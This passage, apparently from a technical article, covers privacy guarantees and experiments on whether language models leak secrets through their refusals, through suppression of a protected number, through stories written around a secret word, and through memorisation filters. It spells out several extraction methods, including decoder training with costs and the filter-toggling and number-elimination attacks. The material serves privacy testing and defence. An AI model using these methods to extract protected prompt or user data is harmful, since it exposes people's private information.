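Averaging still works against Laplace noise, but each repetition adds to the total privacy loss. The 288 repetitions of the pair would bring that total to 57.6, which is no protection. The system therefore needs a limit on the total loss, called a privacy budget, and must refuse every new query once the limit is reached. A budget of 1 allows ten queries at 0.1 each and keeps a belief of 50% from rising above 73%. These refusals are simulatable because they depend only on the queries sent so far.

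The system could answer 1,000 counting queries within a budget of 1 by allowing each a loss of 0.001, but the noise in each answer would then have a standard deviation of about 1,400. A variant of the definition allows the loss to exceed the limit with a tiny probability. If that probability is one in a million, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of about 170 is enough. Under this variant, the noise grows with the square root of the number of queries instead of the number itself.

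### What the guarantee does not cover

Differential privacy lets an adversary learn facts about groups. If a study finds that smoking causes cancer, an insurer may conclude that a known smoker is at risk. Dwork and colleagues do not count this as a breach, because the study would have found the same without that smoker's record. The distinction may matter little to the smoker if the insurer raises the premium either way. Preventing this kind of inference requires restricting which statistics a system gives out or how people may use them.

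The guarantee also weakens when several records reveal the same secret. Suppose five members of a family catch an infection together. At a total loss of 0.2 per record, their five records could change the odds by a factor of *e*^(5 × 0.2), or 2.7. An adversary's belief that the family was infected could rise from 50% to 73%, compared with 55% if only one record revealed it. The administrator can treat the household as the unit of protection, but must then add up to five times as much noise. This works only for connections that the administrator knows about.

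A large budget can make the guarantee almost meaningless. Francis and colleagues note that the US Census Bureau planned a budget of about 20 for its 2020 census. If the bureau had spent all of it on one count, rounding the noisy result to the nearest whole number would almost always have given the exact figure. A statistical office spreads its budget over many tables, so each table gets more noise. But for someone who appears in all of them, the formal limit on the change in odds is still a factor of *e*^20, or about 485 million. An office that relies on such a budget needs other evidence that its tables are safe, such as the results of attempted attacks.

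### Is the lost accuracy worth it?

Noise distorts counts of small groups the most. Noise with a standard deviation of 14 hardly matters in a count of 10,000, but it makes a count of eight patients with a rare disease meaningless. This is partly unavoidable, because noise that hides whether one person belongs to a group also hides much of what is specific to eight people.

Francis and colleagues object mainly to the privacy budget, because a hospital analyst who keeps thinking of new questions will eventually run out of answers, whereas Diffix Elm never stops answering. They accept that Elm gives weaker protection than differential privacy with a small ε, but say that an adversary would need very rare kinds of prior knowledge to exploit the difference. They also argue that ordinary anonymisation has a good record, because few malicious re-identifications have been reported. That is weak evidence,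 since a successful adversary would have little reason to report it.

Dwork and colleagues reply that differential privacy sacrifices no extra accuracy, because the noise it requires matches the minimum needed to resist the attacks. A system that answered about *n* varied counting queries with errors far below √*n* would be open to reconstruction whatever definition of privacy its designers used. This is a persuasive reply to anyone who hopes for many accurate answers without risk. But it compares only rates of growth, and a constant factor of five or ten in the noise can matter a great deal to an analyst. It is also less persuasive for systems like Elm, which restrict the queries that make reconstruction possible.

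Reconstruction does more harm when the adversary can tell which of the recovered records are correct. The blog *Ted is writing things* describes a method that Dick, Dwork and colleagues developed for this. The adversary runs the reconstruction many times and looks for records that appear in every result, which are much more likely to be real.

A mathematical guarantee also covers only what the mathematics describes. Francis and colleagues point out that researchers found severe side-channel leaks in several prominent systems built for differential privacy. These leaks reveal data through something other than the answers, such as how long a query takes. Programmers can fix such faults without changing the definition of differential privacy, but an administrator has to test these systems too.

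Gadotti and colleagues suggest less demanding precautions for systems that do not offer differential privacy. An administrator can require users to log in, watch for suspicious series of queries, and delay or charge for each query. They acknowledge that an adversary could vary the queries and spread them over a long period.

Governments have not settled the question either. The US Census Bureau adopted differential privacy for the 2020 census after reconstructing records from its own earlier tables. The Department of Commerce's 2026 ban on random noise rules out this method. Rounding to the nearest ten, which adds no random noise, would turn both lupus counts, 417 and 418, into 420.

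An employer who could choose its own queries might still tell a count of 417 from one of 418 by adding people it knew to have lupus to the group, one at a time, until the rounded figure changed to 430. This would take eight people if the count were 417 and seven if it were 418. Readers of a published table cannot add people to its groups, so rounding protects a fixed set of tables better than it protects a system that answers queries on demand.

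## How can one test whether a model's refusal depends on the secret?

A database auditor follows a written rule, so one can prove that its refusals are simulatable, meaning that an adversary could predict them without the protected data. A language model's refusals come from its training, and nobody can extract a rule for them from the model, so a tester has to determine by experiment whether they depend on the secret.

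The experiment builds on noninterference, an older idea from computer security. *AgentSecBench* (2026) describes it as the question of whether changing a protected input can affect an output that others can observe. If a program always responds to the same input in the same way, two runs with different secrets and different outputs prove a violation. One such pair isn't enough for a language model, because its responses can vary even when the input stays the same. *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (2026), which applies the idea to security test results, therefore requires only that the results have the same distribution under both conditions, so a tester has to show a violation statistically.

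### The same queries with a different secret

Suppose an insurer puts a customer's file in an assistant's prompt and tells the assistant to keep the diagnosis private. A tester prepares two versions of the file, identical except that one gives the diagnosis as lupus and the other as asthma. With each version in the prompt, the tester sends the assistant the same queries many times, each time in a new conversation, and labels every response as an answer, a hedge, a refusal or "I don't know". If the labels occur at different rates for the two versions, the assistant's choice of response leaks information about the diagnosis.

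The versions should differ only in the protected fact. If the second file contained no diagnosis, a difference in refusals might show only that the assistant refuses more often when a file mentions any illness. That would also be a leak, but of whether the file mentions an illness.

The tester should also switch between the versions in random order, because the system may change during the test. Fairoze and colleagues report that on 15 May 2026 xAI retired two of the models they were studying and silently redirected requests for the old names to other models. If a tester had finished testing one version of the file before that date and started on the other after it, a difference between two models would have looked like a leak.

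Counting refusals alone can miss a leak. In this invented example, the assistant refuses equally often for both diagnoses:

| Response | Lupus | Asthma | Effect on the odds of lupus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 80% | 80% | None |
| Hedge | 12% | 4% | Multiplied by 3 |
| "I don't know" | 3% | 11% | Multiplied by 0.27 |
| Answer | 5% | 5% | None, apart from what the answer says |

A refusal can also hide how much a model would disclose in another format. *Protecting Bystander Privacy via Selective Hearing in Audio LLMs* (2025) describes models trained to refuse questions about bystanders in a recording. After this training, Qwen-2.5-Omni refused 92% of open-ended questions about bystanders. But when given four possible answers and no "I don't know" option, it chose the right one 55% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

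Some models choose from a fixed list of options and give each option a score. *TUPLE-Bench* (2026) tests whether such a model can choose "withhold" while its scores for the other options still identify the secret. This matters wherever users can see the scores.

### How many responses does a test need?

Suppose the assistant refuses 90% of the time if the customer has lupus and 80% of the time if the customer has asthma. The tester wants an 80% chance of detecting this difference, and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. The standard approximation for the number of responses per version is

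*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2) / (0.9 − 0.8)² = 196

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% chance. The tester therefore needs about 200 responses for each version, or 400 in total. Smaller differences require many more responses, about 680 per version to tell 90% from 85% and about 14,700 per version to tell 90% from 89%.

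The formula assumes that the responses are independent. Suppose the tester compares ten files of customers with lupus with ten files of other customers, and collects 20 responses for each file. Responses about the same file tend to resemble each other, because something else in the file may make the assistant more cautious. If the correlation between them is 0.3, the 200 responses per condition are worth only

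200 / (1 + 19 × 0.3) ≈ 30

independent ones. In one of Fairoze and colleagues' experiments with two-digit secrets, each run tested only ten secrets. The share that they recovered exactly from Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 38% over five runs, but with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points.

### What does an adversary learn from a refusal?

If a model refuses 90% of the time when the secret is lupus and 80% of the time when it isn't, one refusal multiplies the odds of lupus by 0.9 / 0.8 = 1.125. An adversary who initially thought lupus was 50% likely would now think it was 53% likely. Ten independent refusals multiply the odds by 1.125¹⁰, or about 3.2, which raises the probability from 50% to about 76%.

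If the customer has lupus, however, the adversary should expect about nine refusals and one answer rather than ten refusals. An answer is half as likely with lupus as with asthma, so receiving one halves the odds of lupus even if its content reveals nothing. The adversary's belief that the customer has lupus then ends at about 59%.

Multiplying the odds in this way is valid only if, for a given diagnosis, one refusal doesn't make the next more likely. Related queries often don't meet this condition. Ten rewordings of one question may all trigger a refusal for the same reason, and then the last nine add no information and the belief stays at 53%. Within one conversation, the model's earlier refusals are part of the text it responds to, so it may repeat them. Reducing the randomness of the model's output also makes repetition more likely.

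An adversary who treated such refusals as independent would become too confident. A tester can avoid this error by treating the whole series as a single response. If the assistant refuses all ten queries in 60% of conversations about the lupus file and in 50% of those about the asthma file, ten refusals multiply the odds that the file is the lupus one by 1.2, regardless of how the refusals depend on each other.

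### Filters that reveal what they block

A refusal depends most clearly on a secret when the system checks the secret directly. Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*, studied filters that stop a language model from repeating its training data word for word. If the model produces a passage while an exact filter is on, the passage cannot have been in the training data. If the filter blocks a passage the model would otherwise have produced, that passage must have been in the training data.

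GitHub's coding assistant Copilot let users turn its filter on and off, so the researchers could send the same query with and without it. They tested code from successive changes to a popular open-source project. With the filter on, Copilot could produce the code from every change after October 2021, so they concluded that GitHub had last collected training data around that date. The test wrongly classified some earlier code as absent from the training data. Copilot's filter seemed to match text only approximately, which could cause such errors.

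They also tested whether a filter could reveal whole secrets. They added 1,000 private encryption keys to their own filter around GPT-Neo, a family of small public models, and recovered about 90% of the keys. Each key took 338,000 to 376,000 queries on average, depending on the model's size. The paper's summary describes the keys as part of the training set, but the experiment only simulated this, and the models had never seen them. The result therefore shows that a filter can leak text the model never learned, but not that any commercial product has leaked a key.

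A refusal can also reveal what other people have asked. Some image classifiers guard against attacks by rejecting any query that closely resembles an earlier one from any user. The researchers sent such a system 1,000 images to represent earlier users' queries, and its rejections then distinguished these from 1,000 new images without error. As with a database auditor, keeping a separate log for each user would prevent this leak but would let an attacker spread suspicious queries over several accounts.

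### Assistants that look up documents

After Debenedetti and colleagues' 2024 USENIX Security paper, other researchers found similar signals in assistants that search a private document collection before answering. The secret is often whether the collection contains a particular document. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a review of this research, reports that such assistants tend to answer more accurately and consistently when they can find the document.

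*Riddle Me This!* (2025) describes a test that uses detailed yes-or-no questions about one document. The researchers noticed that assistants often replied "I don't know" when the document was missing. They considered this stronger evidence that the document was missing than a wrong answer, since an assistant that had found it, or a similar one, would probably have tried to answer. Their score for a document therefore adds a point for each correct answer and subtracts a penalty for each "I don't know". *Five Queries Are Enough* (2026) also relies on assistants responding differently without the document, and expects them either to invent an answer or to refuse.

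In these tests a refusal suggests that the document does not exist, but a refusal can also suggest that it does. *Stored Is Not Supported* (2026) points out that an assistant reveals that records exist when it says it has records the user may not see. It proposes that "withheld" and "unknown" should look identical to the user where the records' existence is sensitive. Public authorities take the same precaution when they uniformly refuse to confirm or deny. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) reports one model whose behaviour might similarly let someone confirm guesses about a secret in its prompt.

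The leak can also occur before the model writes anything. *Entity-Collision* (2026) describes a memory system for AI agents that ranked all users' records together, including those the searcher was not allowed to see, so the hidden records affected the positions of the permitted ones. After correcting this, the developers compared one user's search results with and without another user's records in the system, and found the same order and scores. They then switched off the access control and confirmed that the other user's records did change the results, which showed that the test could detect a leak.

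This step is a positive control. Someone testing refusals can do the same by instructing an assistant to refuse only for lupus and checking that the test detects the difference.

### Controls for a sound test

Testers looking for hidden leakage should first check whether the model reveals the secret when asked directly. Fairoze and colleagues sent eight models five direct requests for each of four secrets, and none of the 160 responses revealed a secret. But each model gave only 20 responses, and a model that complied with 10% of direct requests would still have a 12% chance of refusing all 20.

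The tester also needs to know how often guessing would succeed. A guess at a single random digit is right 10% of the time, but if 70% of the customers in a test have asthma, a program that always guesses "asthma" is right 70% of the time. Fairoze and colleagues used decoders, which are programs trained to guess the secret from the model's responses. To measure how well a decoder could do without real information, they trained identical decoders on the same responses with the secrets shuffled. These gained an advantage of at most 0.02, so the much better results of the original decoders did not come from the training procedure.

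The test should also include secrets that the decoder did not see in training, since otherwise it may only recognise familiar cases. This is hard when there are few possible values. In Fairoze and colleagues' tests, every one- and two-digit secret used for scoring also appeared in the training data, although the responses were new. Only five of the 98 four-digit secrets and none of the eight-digit ones appeared there. The researchers argue that the overlap is realistic, because an adversary could train on every possible short secret. This is a fair defence of the results as a measure of risk, but only the results for longer secrets show that a decoder can recover values it has never seen.

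Reporting the best of many results exaggerates leakage. If a tester tries 18 prompts on a model that leaks nothing and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95¹⁸ ≈ 60%

assuming that the tests are independent. The simplest correction divides the 5% by 18, which raises the requirement in the lupus example from about 200 responses per version to about 370. Another solution is to choose the best prompt on one set of responses and measure its leakage on a new set. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026), which compares the outputs of two models on many groups of prompts, instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the differences it reports.

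Fairoze and colleagues report the best result over 18 prompts and several decoders, without correcting for having picked the best. Luck in that selection could have inflated results close to chance, but it cannot explain the cases where a decoder recovered nearly every secret.

Finally, the tester has to decide what counts as a leak. The refusal rate alone is a poor measure. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of protections for document-retrieval systems, notes that this rate measures compliance with a policy, not whether the system still holds the sensitive information. A refusal may even state the secret. In an experiment described in *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026), 52 of 895 responses to adversarial requests contained a protected value, and 27 of those 52 were refusals that quoted the value while declining to give it.

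A judge that reads the text would catch those 27 but might miss subtler signals. Fairoze and colleagues compared a language-model judge, which looked for explicit mentions of a user's stored memories, with a decoder trained on the responses of the model under test. They scored each by the share of memories it detected minus the share of absent memories it wrongly reported. The decoder scored 0.319 and the judge 0.058. Part of this gap arose because the decoder reported memories much more readily. When the decoder was compared at the judge's rate of wrongly reporting absent memories, 2.4%, it detected 14% of the memories and the judge 8.2%.

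*SNEAK* (2026) gives a second model a message and a list of candidate words, and measures leakage as the probability that this model assigns to the secret word, rather than asking a judge for an opinion. The order of the words is random, so that a bias towards the option labelled "A" cannot distort the result.

### Planted markers

Testers can also plant the secret themselves. In *ContextLeak*, Choi, Cao and colleagues (2025) audit systems whose prompts contain examples from private data, such as patients' records. In each run, there is a 50% chance that they replace one record with a distinctive marker. The auditor sees only the output and guesses whether the prompt contained the marker. An accuracy of 50% over many runs means the audit detected no leakage, and 100% means the output always revealed whether the marker was present.

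The results also give a minimum for ε, the privacy loss in differential privacy. If TPR is the share of runs with the marker in which the auditor reports it, and FPR is the share of runs without it in which the auditor reports it wrongly, then

ε ≥ the larger of ln(TPR / FPR) and ln((1 − FPR) / (1 − TPR))

The same formula works for refusals. If an auditor guesses "lupus" after every refusal, TPR is 0.9 and FPR is 0.8. The two terms are 0.12 and 0.69, so ε must be at least 0.69. The larger term comes from the answers, which are rarer and more informative than refusals. This calculation uses the true rates, which a tester can only estimate. With 200 responses per version, using the cautious ends of both 95% confidence intervals would lower that bound to about 0.02.

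Choi and colleagues use conspicuous markers, such as random strings of characters or false statements, to measure the worst case. An ordinary patient's record might leak much less. An audit of typical records would be more representative, but it could miss the danger to someone with a very unusual record.

### What does a failed attack show?

Choi and colleagues compared two attacks on the same defences. The strongest defence used a second language model to inspect each output and replace it if it contained sensitive information. Against this defence, an attack that tried to make the model release any private data did no better than guessing. The other attack, which needed only a detectable change in the output when the marker was present, revealed the marker in full under every defence. A tester who tried only the first attack might therefore have wrongly declared the system safe.

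An attack therefore gives only a lower bound on leakage, since a better attack might reveal more. Debenedetti and colleagues used such a bound to disprove the privacy guarantee of a system that removed near-duplicate images from its data before differentially private training. The system's calculated values of ε were 1, 1.5 and 3, but their attack showed that the real values were at least 7.5, 17 and 22. The calculation assumed that adding one record changed the training data by only one record, but it could cause the system to remove many similar ones.

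When an attack finds less leakage than a guarantee allows, either the attack is weak or the guarantee is too pessimistic. Choi and colleagues found such a gap in defences that divide the private examples into groups, query the model separately with each group and combine the outputs with noise. When they used a single group, the measured leakage nearly matched the theoretical value. This suggests that dividing the examples gives some protection that the guarantee does not include.

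Testers can also measure how much a limited search misses. In *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026), researchers trained models to know fictitious 16-character secrets and to refuse requests for them. They recorded the outcome of every query in some small sets, so they knew which queries caused a leak and could check how many of those a shorter search found. Even a complete record covers only the kind of leak being tested for, which here was the full secret, in plain text or one common encoding, within the first 256 tokens (words or parts of words) of a response.

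The same caution applies when refusal rates look equal. Suppose the assistant refuses 170 of 200 queries for each version of the file. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −7 to +7 percentage points, so the true rates could be 88% for the lupus version and 82% for the other. At those rates, 88 refusals and 12 answers to 100 independent queries would raise an adversary's belief in lupus from 50% to 79%. Narrowing the interval to ±1 point would take about 9,800 responses per version. A tester should therefore decide beforehand how large a difference would matter, given how many queries an adversary could send, and collect enough responses to rule out a difference that large.

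## Do a model's ordinary answers reveal a secret it refuses to state?

A language model may refuse every question about a secret in the same way, whatever the secret is, and still reveal it in its answers to other questions. Fairoze and colleagues tested this by putting a random number in a model's prompt with an instruction to keep it private. They then asked for harmless things, such as a list of random numbers, a recipe or a trivia quiz. The models refused all 160 direct requests for the number, but some of their answers to the harmless requests contained enough information to recover it.

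The researchers tested eight commercial models in April 2026, with secrets of one, two, four and eight digits. For each model and secret length, they drew 1,000 random secrets and collected ten responses per secret to each of 18 requests. They then trained decoders, most of them small language models, to predict the digits from the responses, and scored each decoder on a held-out tenth of the sample.

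### What the decoders recovered

With one-digit secrets, the best decoder recovered every secret from six of the eight models. With two digits, it recovered every secret from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. With four digits, it recovered 82% of the secrets from Opus and 44% from Gemini 3.1 Pro, while a guess would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right.

The 82% figure depended on choosing each request based on the digits already guessed. With fixed requests, the result for Opus was 44%, and the result for Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 44% to 23%.

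With eight digits, the decoder recovered at most 41% of the individual digits, compared with 10% for guessing. It recovered the first digit most often, and for Gemini 3.1 Pro it always did.

Fairoze and colleagues report that the decoders never did better than chance at four digits or more for two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 nano and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast. But they also report that the decoders got the first digit of eight-digit secrets right more than 30% of the time for every model except GPT-5.4 nano, and therefore for Grok 4.1 Fast. With about 100 secrets in each test, picking the luckiest of many attempts might raise the result from the 10% expected by chance to 19%, the figure for GPT-5.4 nano, but is very unlikely to raise it to 30%. Grok 4.1 Fast therefore probably leaked a little information about its secrets.

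The perfect scores for two digits partly reflect the overlap mentioned earlier, since all of the tested numbers were in the decoders' training data. In another test, with ten two-digit secrets that were not in the training data, the decoder got 43% of the digits right for Opus and 70% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Other differences between the tests may explain part of the drop.

### How a missing number gives itself away

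Fairoze and colleagues attribute the leak to suppression, a model's tendency to avoid producing the value it has to protect. An idealised case shows how this could work. Suppose a model protects one of the 100 numbers from 00 to 99, never prints it, and chooses among the other 99 with equal probability. An adversary asks for random numbers and crosses off each one that appears. After *m* numbers, the expected count of harmless numbers still on the list is

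99 × (98/99)^*m*

After the model has given 460 numbers, the list of numbers it has not given contains the secret and, on average, about 0.9 others. After 900, that average falls to about 0.01, so the adversary almost certainly has the secret. At 20 numbers per answer, 460 numbers would take 23 answers, none of which would contain the secret.

A model that printed the protected number exactly as often as any other number would leak nothing in this way. It would print the secret about once in every 100 numbers, but nobody could tell which number was the secret. A developer who tells the model never to output the number rules out this protection.

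Fairoze and colleagues measure suppression as

1 − (how often the model prints the secret) / (how often chance would produce it)

so a model that never prints the secret scores 1 and one that treats it like any other number scores 0.

Crossing off whole numbers would be slow for longer secrets. A four-digit secret has 9,999 harmless alternatives, and the adversary would need to see about 92,000 numbers to reduce those alternatives to one. The decoders succeeded with far fewer, so they must also have used other information. Since the first digit leaked most, the models may also have avoided numbers that began with the secret's first digit.

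### Why the decoder needs training

Real models don't choose numbers evenly, even when no number is secret. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) reports that models trained to follow instructions avoid round numbers and the lowest and highest numbers in a range. If a model rarely prints 00, 99 or any multiple of ten, an adversary who crosses off the numbers it does print will be left with about a dozen candidates, and the absence of a secret such as 50 will not be unusual.

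Suppression is also often incomplete. Opus had a score of 0.63, so it printed the secret about 37% as often as expected by chance. In 460 numbers, the secret would appear 1.7 times on average, with about an 18% chance of not appearing at all. The decoder has to detect that a number appears less often than this particular model would normally print it, and it can learn the normal rate only from many responses whose secrets are known.

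An adversary can produce such responses by putting its own secrets into prompts for the same public model. For two-digit secrets, accuracy levelled off after 2,000 to 4,000 responses. Generating 4,000 responses cost from $3 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to $209 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The four-digit method cost about $5,000 for Opus. The adversary pays once per model and can then use the decoder against anyone who uses that model, but it has to know which model the target uses and how long the secret is.

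A decoder can also learn the secret from responses with no digits in them. Fairoze and colleagues sent 178 requests from real users to six of the models, each time with a one-digit secret in the prompt, and then deleted every digit from the responses. For Opus, a decoder that used a numerical summary of the text's meaning still found the secret 61% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. For GPT-5.4, a decoder that used only the length of the responses found it 41% of the time.

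These results are surprising, because requests for ordinary prose revealed almost nothing about two-digit secrets. The results may differ because one digit is easier to recover than two. But if the researchers collected responses for different secrets at different times, changes in the service could also have helped the decoder. Their control, which shuffled the secrets among the responses, would not detect this.

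### Does suppression cause the leak?

If suppression is the cause, models that suppress more should leak more. Fairoze and colleagues measured leakage by how uncertain the decoder remained about a two-digit secret. This uncertainty ranges from 6.64 bits with no leakage, when all 100 numbers are equally likely, to zero with full leakage. Across the eight models, the rank correlation between suppression and leakage was 0.95, where 1 would mean that both put the models in the same order.

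Most of this correlation comes from the gap between models that leak a lot and models that leak very little. Among the three models that the researchers class as leaky for this comparison, it was only 0.50. With three models and no ties, the correlation can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1, so we can infer almost nothing from this figure. Opus suppressed the secret slightly less than GPT-5.4 (0.63 against 0.69) but leaked more, leaving 4.18 bits of uncertainty against 5.54.

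Changing the instruction is a more direct test. The researchers trained each decoder on responses to one standard instruction and then used it on responses to others, which ranged from a long formal policy to a single line. In one variant, the secret was an account PIN in a file of notes about the user. The table shows the percentage of digits that the decoder got right, where guessing gives 10%:

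| Model | Formal policy | Standard instruction | One line | Notes file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64 | 43 | 5 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 | 11 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68 | 70 | 69 | 66 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 30 | 23 | 24 | 7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 62 | 42 | 17 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 |

A more forceful instruction made Opus and GPT-5.4 suppress the secret number more, but also made the number easier to recover. Gemini 3.1 Pro suppressed the number almost completely under every instruction, but still leaked information about it each time.

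The low scores on the right could just mean that a decoder trained on the standard instruction no longer fitted the responses. A poor fit can't explain the rise under the formal policy, since it should lower accuracy there too. But the table is based on ten secrets and a single run, and the instructions differ in length and format as well as forcefulness.

The best evidence comes from prompts that contained several numbers, only one of which the model had to protect. The decoder recovered the protected two-digit number from Gemini 3.1 Pro in 54% to 62% of attempts, depending on the arrangement, but its guesses matched the other numbers no more often than chance. So being in the prompt was not enough to expose a number. Since the decoder had learned to look for protected values, its failure to find the others doesn't prove that they had no effect on the answers. But the models also printed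 the protected number less often than the others. Opus printed it two to eleven times less often, and Gemini 3.1 Pro never printed it.

The same test suggests that secrets may be safer in a realistic prompt. When the protected number was one line in a file of notes and the prompt contained several other numbers, the decoder's success rate fell from 38% to 3% with Opus and from 49% to 1% with GPT-5.4. With four-digit secrets, the decoder recovered between 0.3% and 2.3% of them from Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is at least 30 times the rate for guessing but far below 82%.

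Evidence from different stages of a model's training is harder to interpret. OLMo-3-32B-Think is an open model whose developers published versions from several stages. After the first stage, in which a model learns only to continue text, the uncertainty about a two-digit secret was 2.91 bits. Training on example conversations lowered it by 0.98 bits, training on people's preferences between answers barely changed it, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers lowered it by another 0.52 bits.

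Training the model to follow instructions thus increased the leak. But the earliest version's output removed more than half of the 6.64 bits of uncertainty about the number, before anyone had trained the model to obey a request for secrecy. Perhaps it repeated the number from its prompt too often instead of avoiding it. Suppression is a good explanation for the commercial models, but a number in the prompt may also affect the output in other ways.

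### Stories written around a secret word

In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) looked for a similar leak in prose. They gave a model one of 15 secret words, such as "violin", "patience" or "invoice", told it not to mention the word or hint at it, and asked for a short story. The same model then read two stories written with different secrets and had to pick the one written with a given word, so guessing would be right half the time. In a harder version, it read one story and had up to 20 attempts to name the word.

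They tested five models in detail. The first three columns of figures show how often the reader matched the word to the right text:

| Model | Story, told not to reveal the word (%) | Story, told to avoid all associations (%) | Short joke (%) | Word named from a story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 27 | 50 | 8 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78 | 25 | 46 | 14 of 30 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 78 | 47 | 55 | 13 of 30 |
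| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70 | 26 | 50 | 8 of 30 |
| GPT-5.4 | 42 | 9 | 50 | 1 of 30 |

No story contained its secret word, but many contained obvious associations. When the secret was "lighthouse", Opus wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase every evening to polish a great lens. A reader can see the connection without training, whereas a number leaves no such clue. Matching stories to secrets did not depend on a model recognising its own style, since Opus matched DeepSeek's stories correctly 87% of the time.

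The percentages are less precise than they look. Fifteen words form 105 pairs, and asking about both words in both orders gives 420 comparisons for each model. The significance tests treat these comparisons as independent, but they are not, because they reuse the same stories. This matters little for a score of 78% but more for GPT-5.4's 42%, which Holtzman and West interpret as a leak in reverse. That interpretation may have some merit, since the score was also below 50% with two other lists of words, at 41% and 33%. But when other models read GPT-5.4's stories, they did no better than chance.

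### Writing towards a secret and away from it

When told to avoid every theme associated with the secret, four of the five models scored well below 50%. With "patience" as the secret, Opus wrote about a man who smashes plates and drives at more than ninety miles an hour. The reader saw nothing patient in the story and chose the other option. An adversary who knew about the instruction could reverse the reader's choice and be right 75% of the time for Opus. The stronger instruction made the exact word much harder to name. Across these five models and two others, readers named it in 2 of 210 attempts, down from 45.

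Sonnet's stories have a gap much like the missing number. Under the stronger instruction, it set 10 or 11 of its 15 stories mainly in a lighthouse, for secrets as unrelated as "copper" and "entropy". When the secret was "lighthouse", it wrote about a hospital waiting room. If two-thirds of its stories for every other secret featured a lighthouse, five in a row without one would occur by chance about 0.4% of the time.

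Holtzman and West also gave the models the word without asking them to keep it secret. The reader then matched stories to words 97% to 100% of the time for every model except Opus, which stayed at 78%. Asking for secrecy therefore reduced the leak in most of the stories, but in the number tests a more forceful request often increased it.

The two results are compatible if a word in the prompt makes related themes more likely in the model's answers and an instruction to hide the word makes them less likely. With a mild instruction, the themes would still appear more often than usual, while a strong one would make them rarer than usual. A random number has no related themes, so the instruction may only make the model avoid the number. The leak would disappear only if the two effects happened to cancel out.

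Studies of models' internal workings partly support the idea that telling a model to ignore something keeps it active. Mann, Saxena and Tandon (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, found that forbidding a model to mention a concept can make the concept more accessible to it, especially after long or related text. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports a more modest effect. A forbidden concept was easier to detect inside the model than one absent from the prompt, but usually harder than one the prompt mentioned openly.

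### Short jokes and decoys

Short jokes revealed nothing to the reader. Opus told the same stock joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 secrets and a joke about a library for the other four, which included "cactus" and "entropy". It also told the library joke when it had no secret. A reader can't see any connection between a library and either of those words. But if Opus always divided the secrets this way, an adversary who knew the pattern could narrow 15 words down to four on hearing the library joke. One joke per word is too few to tell whether the pattern is stable. The jokes had no recognisable theme, but a trained decoder might still find something in them.

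Longer jokes did leak the secret, with scores of 72% for Sonnet and 70% for DeepSeek. In five-paragraph essays, only Llama's choice of topics revealed it, at 71%. A longer text gives a model more choices that a secret can influence, but a rigid format seems to remove some of them.

Holtzman and West also tested a decoy by telling the model to focus on a second word instead of the secret. For Llama, the reader's success rate with the real secret fell from 79% to 51%, and its success rate with the decoy was 71%. For DeepSeek and Opus, the success rate with the real secret fell by 16 to 19 points. For Sonnet, the decoy did not help hide the secret.

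In 75 further attempts to name the words outright, readers found the real secret 12 times and the decoy 9 times, but never both from the same story. Holtzman and West take this as a sign that a model writes towards one concept at a time. But with so few successes, the chance of seeing no overlap would be about one in five even if finding the secret and finding the decoy were unrelated.

### Do more capable models leak more?

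Fairoze and colleagues say that more capable models leak more, because they follow instructions more closely. Their direct evidence is weak. Among the eight models, those with higher ratings on Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers, printed less varied digits (rank correlation −0.81). But the comparison measures the variety of digits, not leakage, and the correlation is no longer statistically significant if one removes either Opus or Flash-Lite. The researchers call the relationship fragile.

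Holtzman and West compared models of different sizes from the same developer, which removes many other differences. Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no leak in their stories, while one with 70 billion scored 84%. Google's Gemma 3 scored 59% with 4 billion parameters and 83% to 84% with 12 and 27 billion. However, the experiments usually used the same model to write and read the stories, so a small model may have missed clues in its own stories that a better reader could have found.

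Earlier research also suggests this. In *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, Gonen, Blevins and colleagues measured "semantic leakage", the influence of irrelevant prompt details on the output, in 13 models. According to Northeastern University's *Why and how AI chatbots are leaking our own information*, the effect is stronger in instruction-trained models that perform better.

Both sets of tests have exceptions. Flash-Lite, one of the smaller commercial models, leaked numbers readily, while GPT-5.4 revealed little in its stories. A plausible reading is that a secret can affect a model's answers only if the model attends to it, and very small models often don't. That would explain why weak and strong models differ without implying that each improvement makes the leak worse.

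### Facts about a user

Numbers and single words are convenient for testing, but an assistant is more likely to hold facts about its user's health, money or family. Fairoze and colleagues took such facts from CIMemories, a collection of invented user profiles. According to *Privacy Collapse* (2026), each profile has about 100 or more attributes and comes with tasks such as writing to a landlord. Fairoze's team put random sets of 15 facts from one profile into the prompt, had Opus carry out the tasks, and trained a decoder to tell from what Opus wrote whether a particular fact had been in the prompt.

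The decoder scored 0.319 in this test, and a language-model judge that looked for explicit mentions scored 0.058. In one email about changes in productivity, Opus mentioned four days of leave for a court case, and both methods detected this. Opus did not mention that the user had read two books on adoption, but the decoder detected that too.

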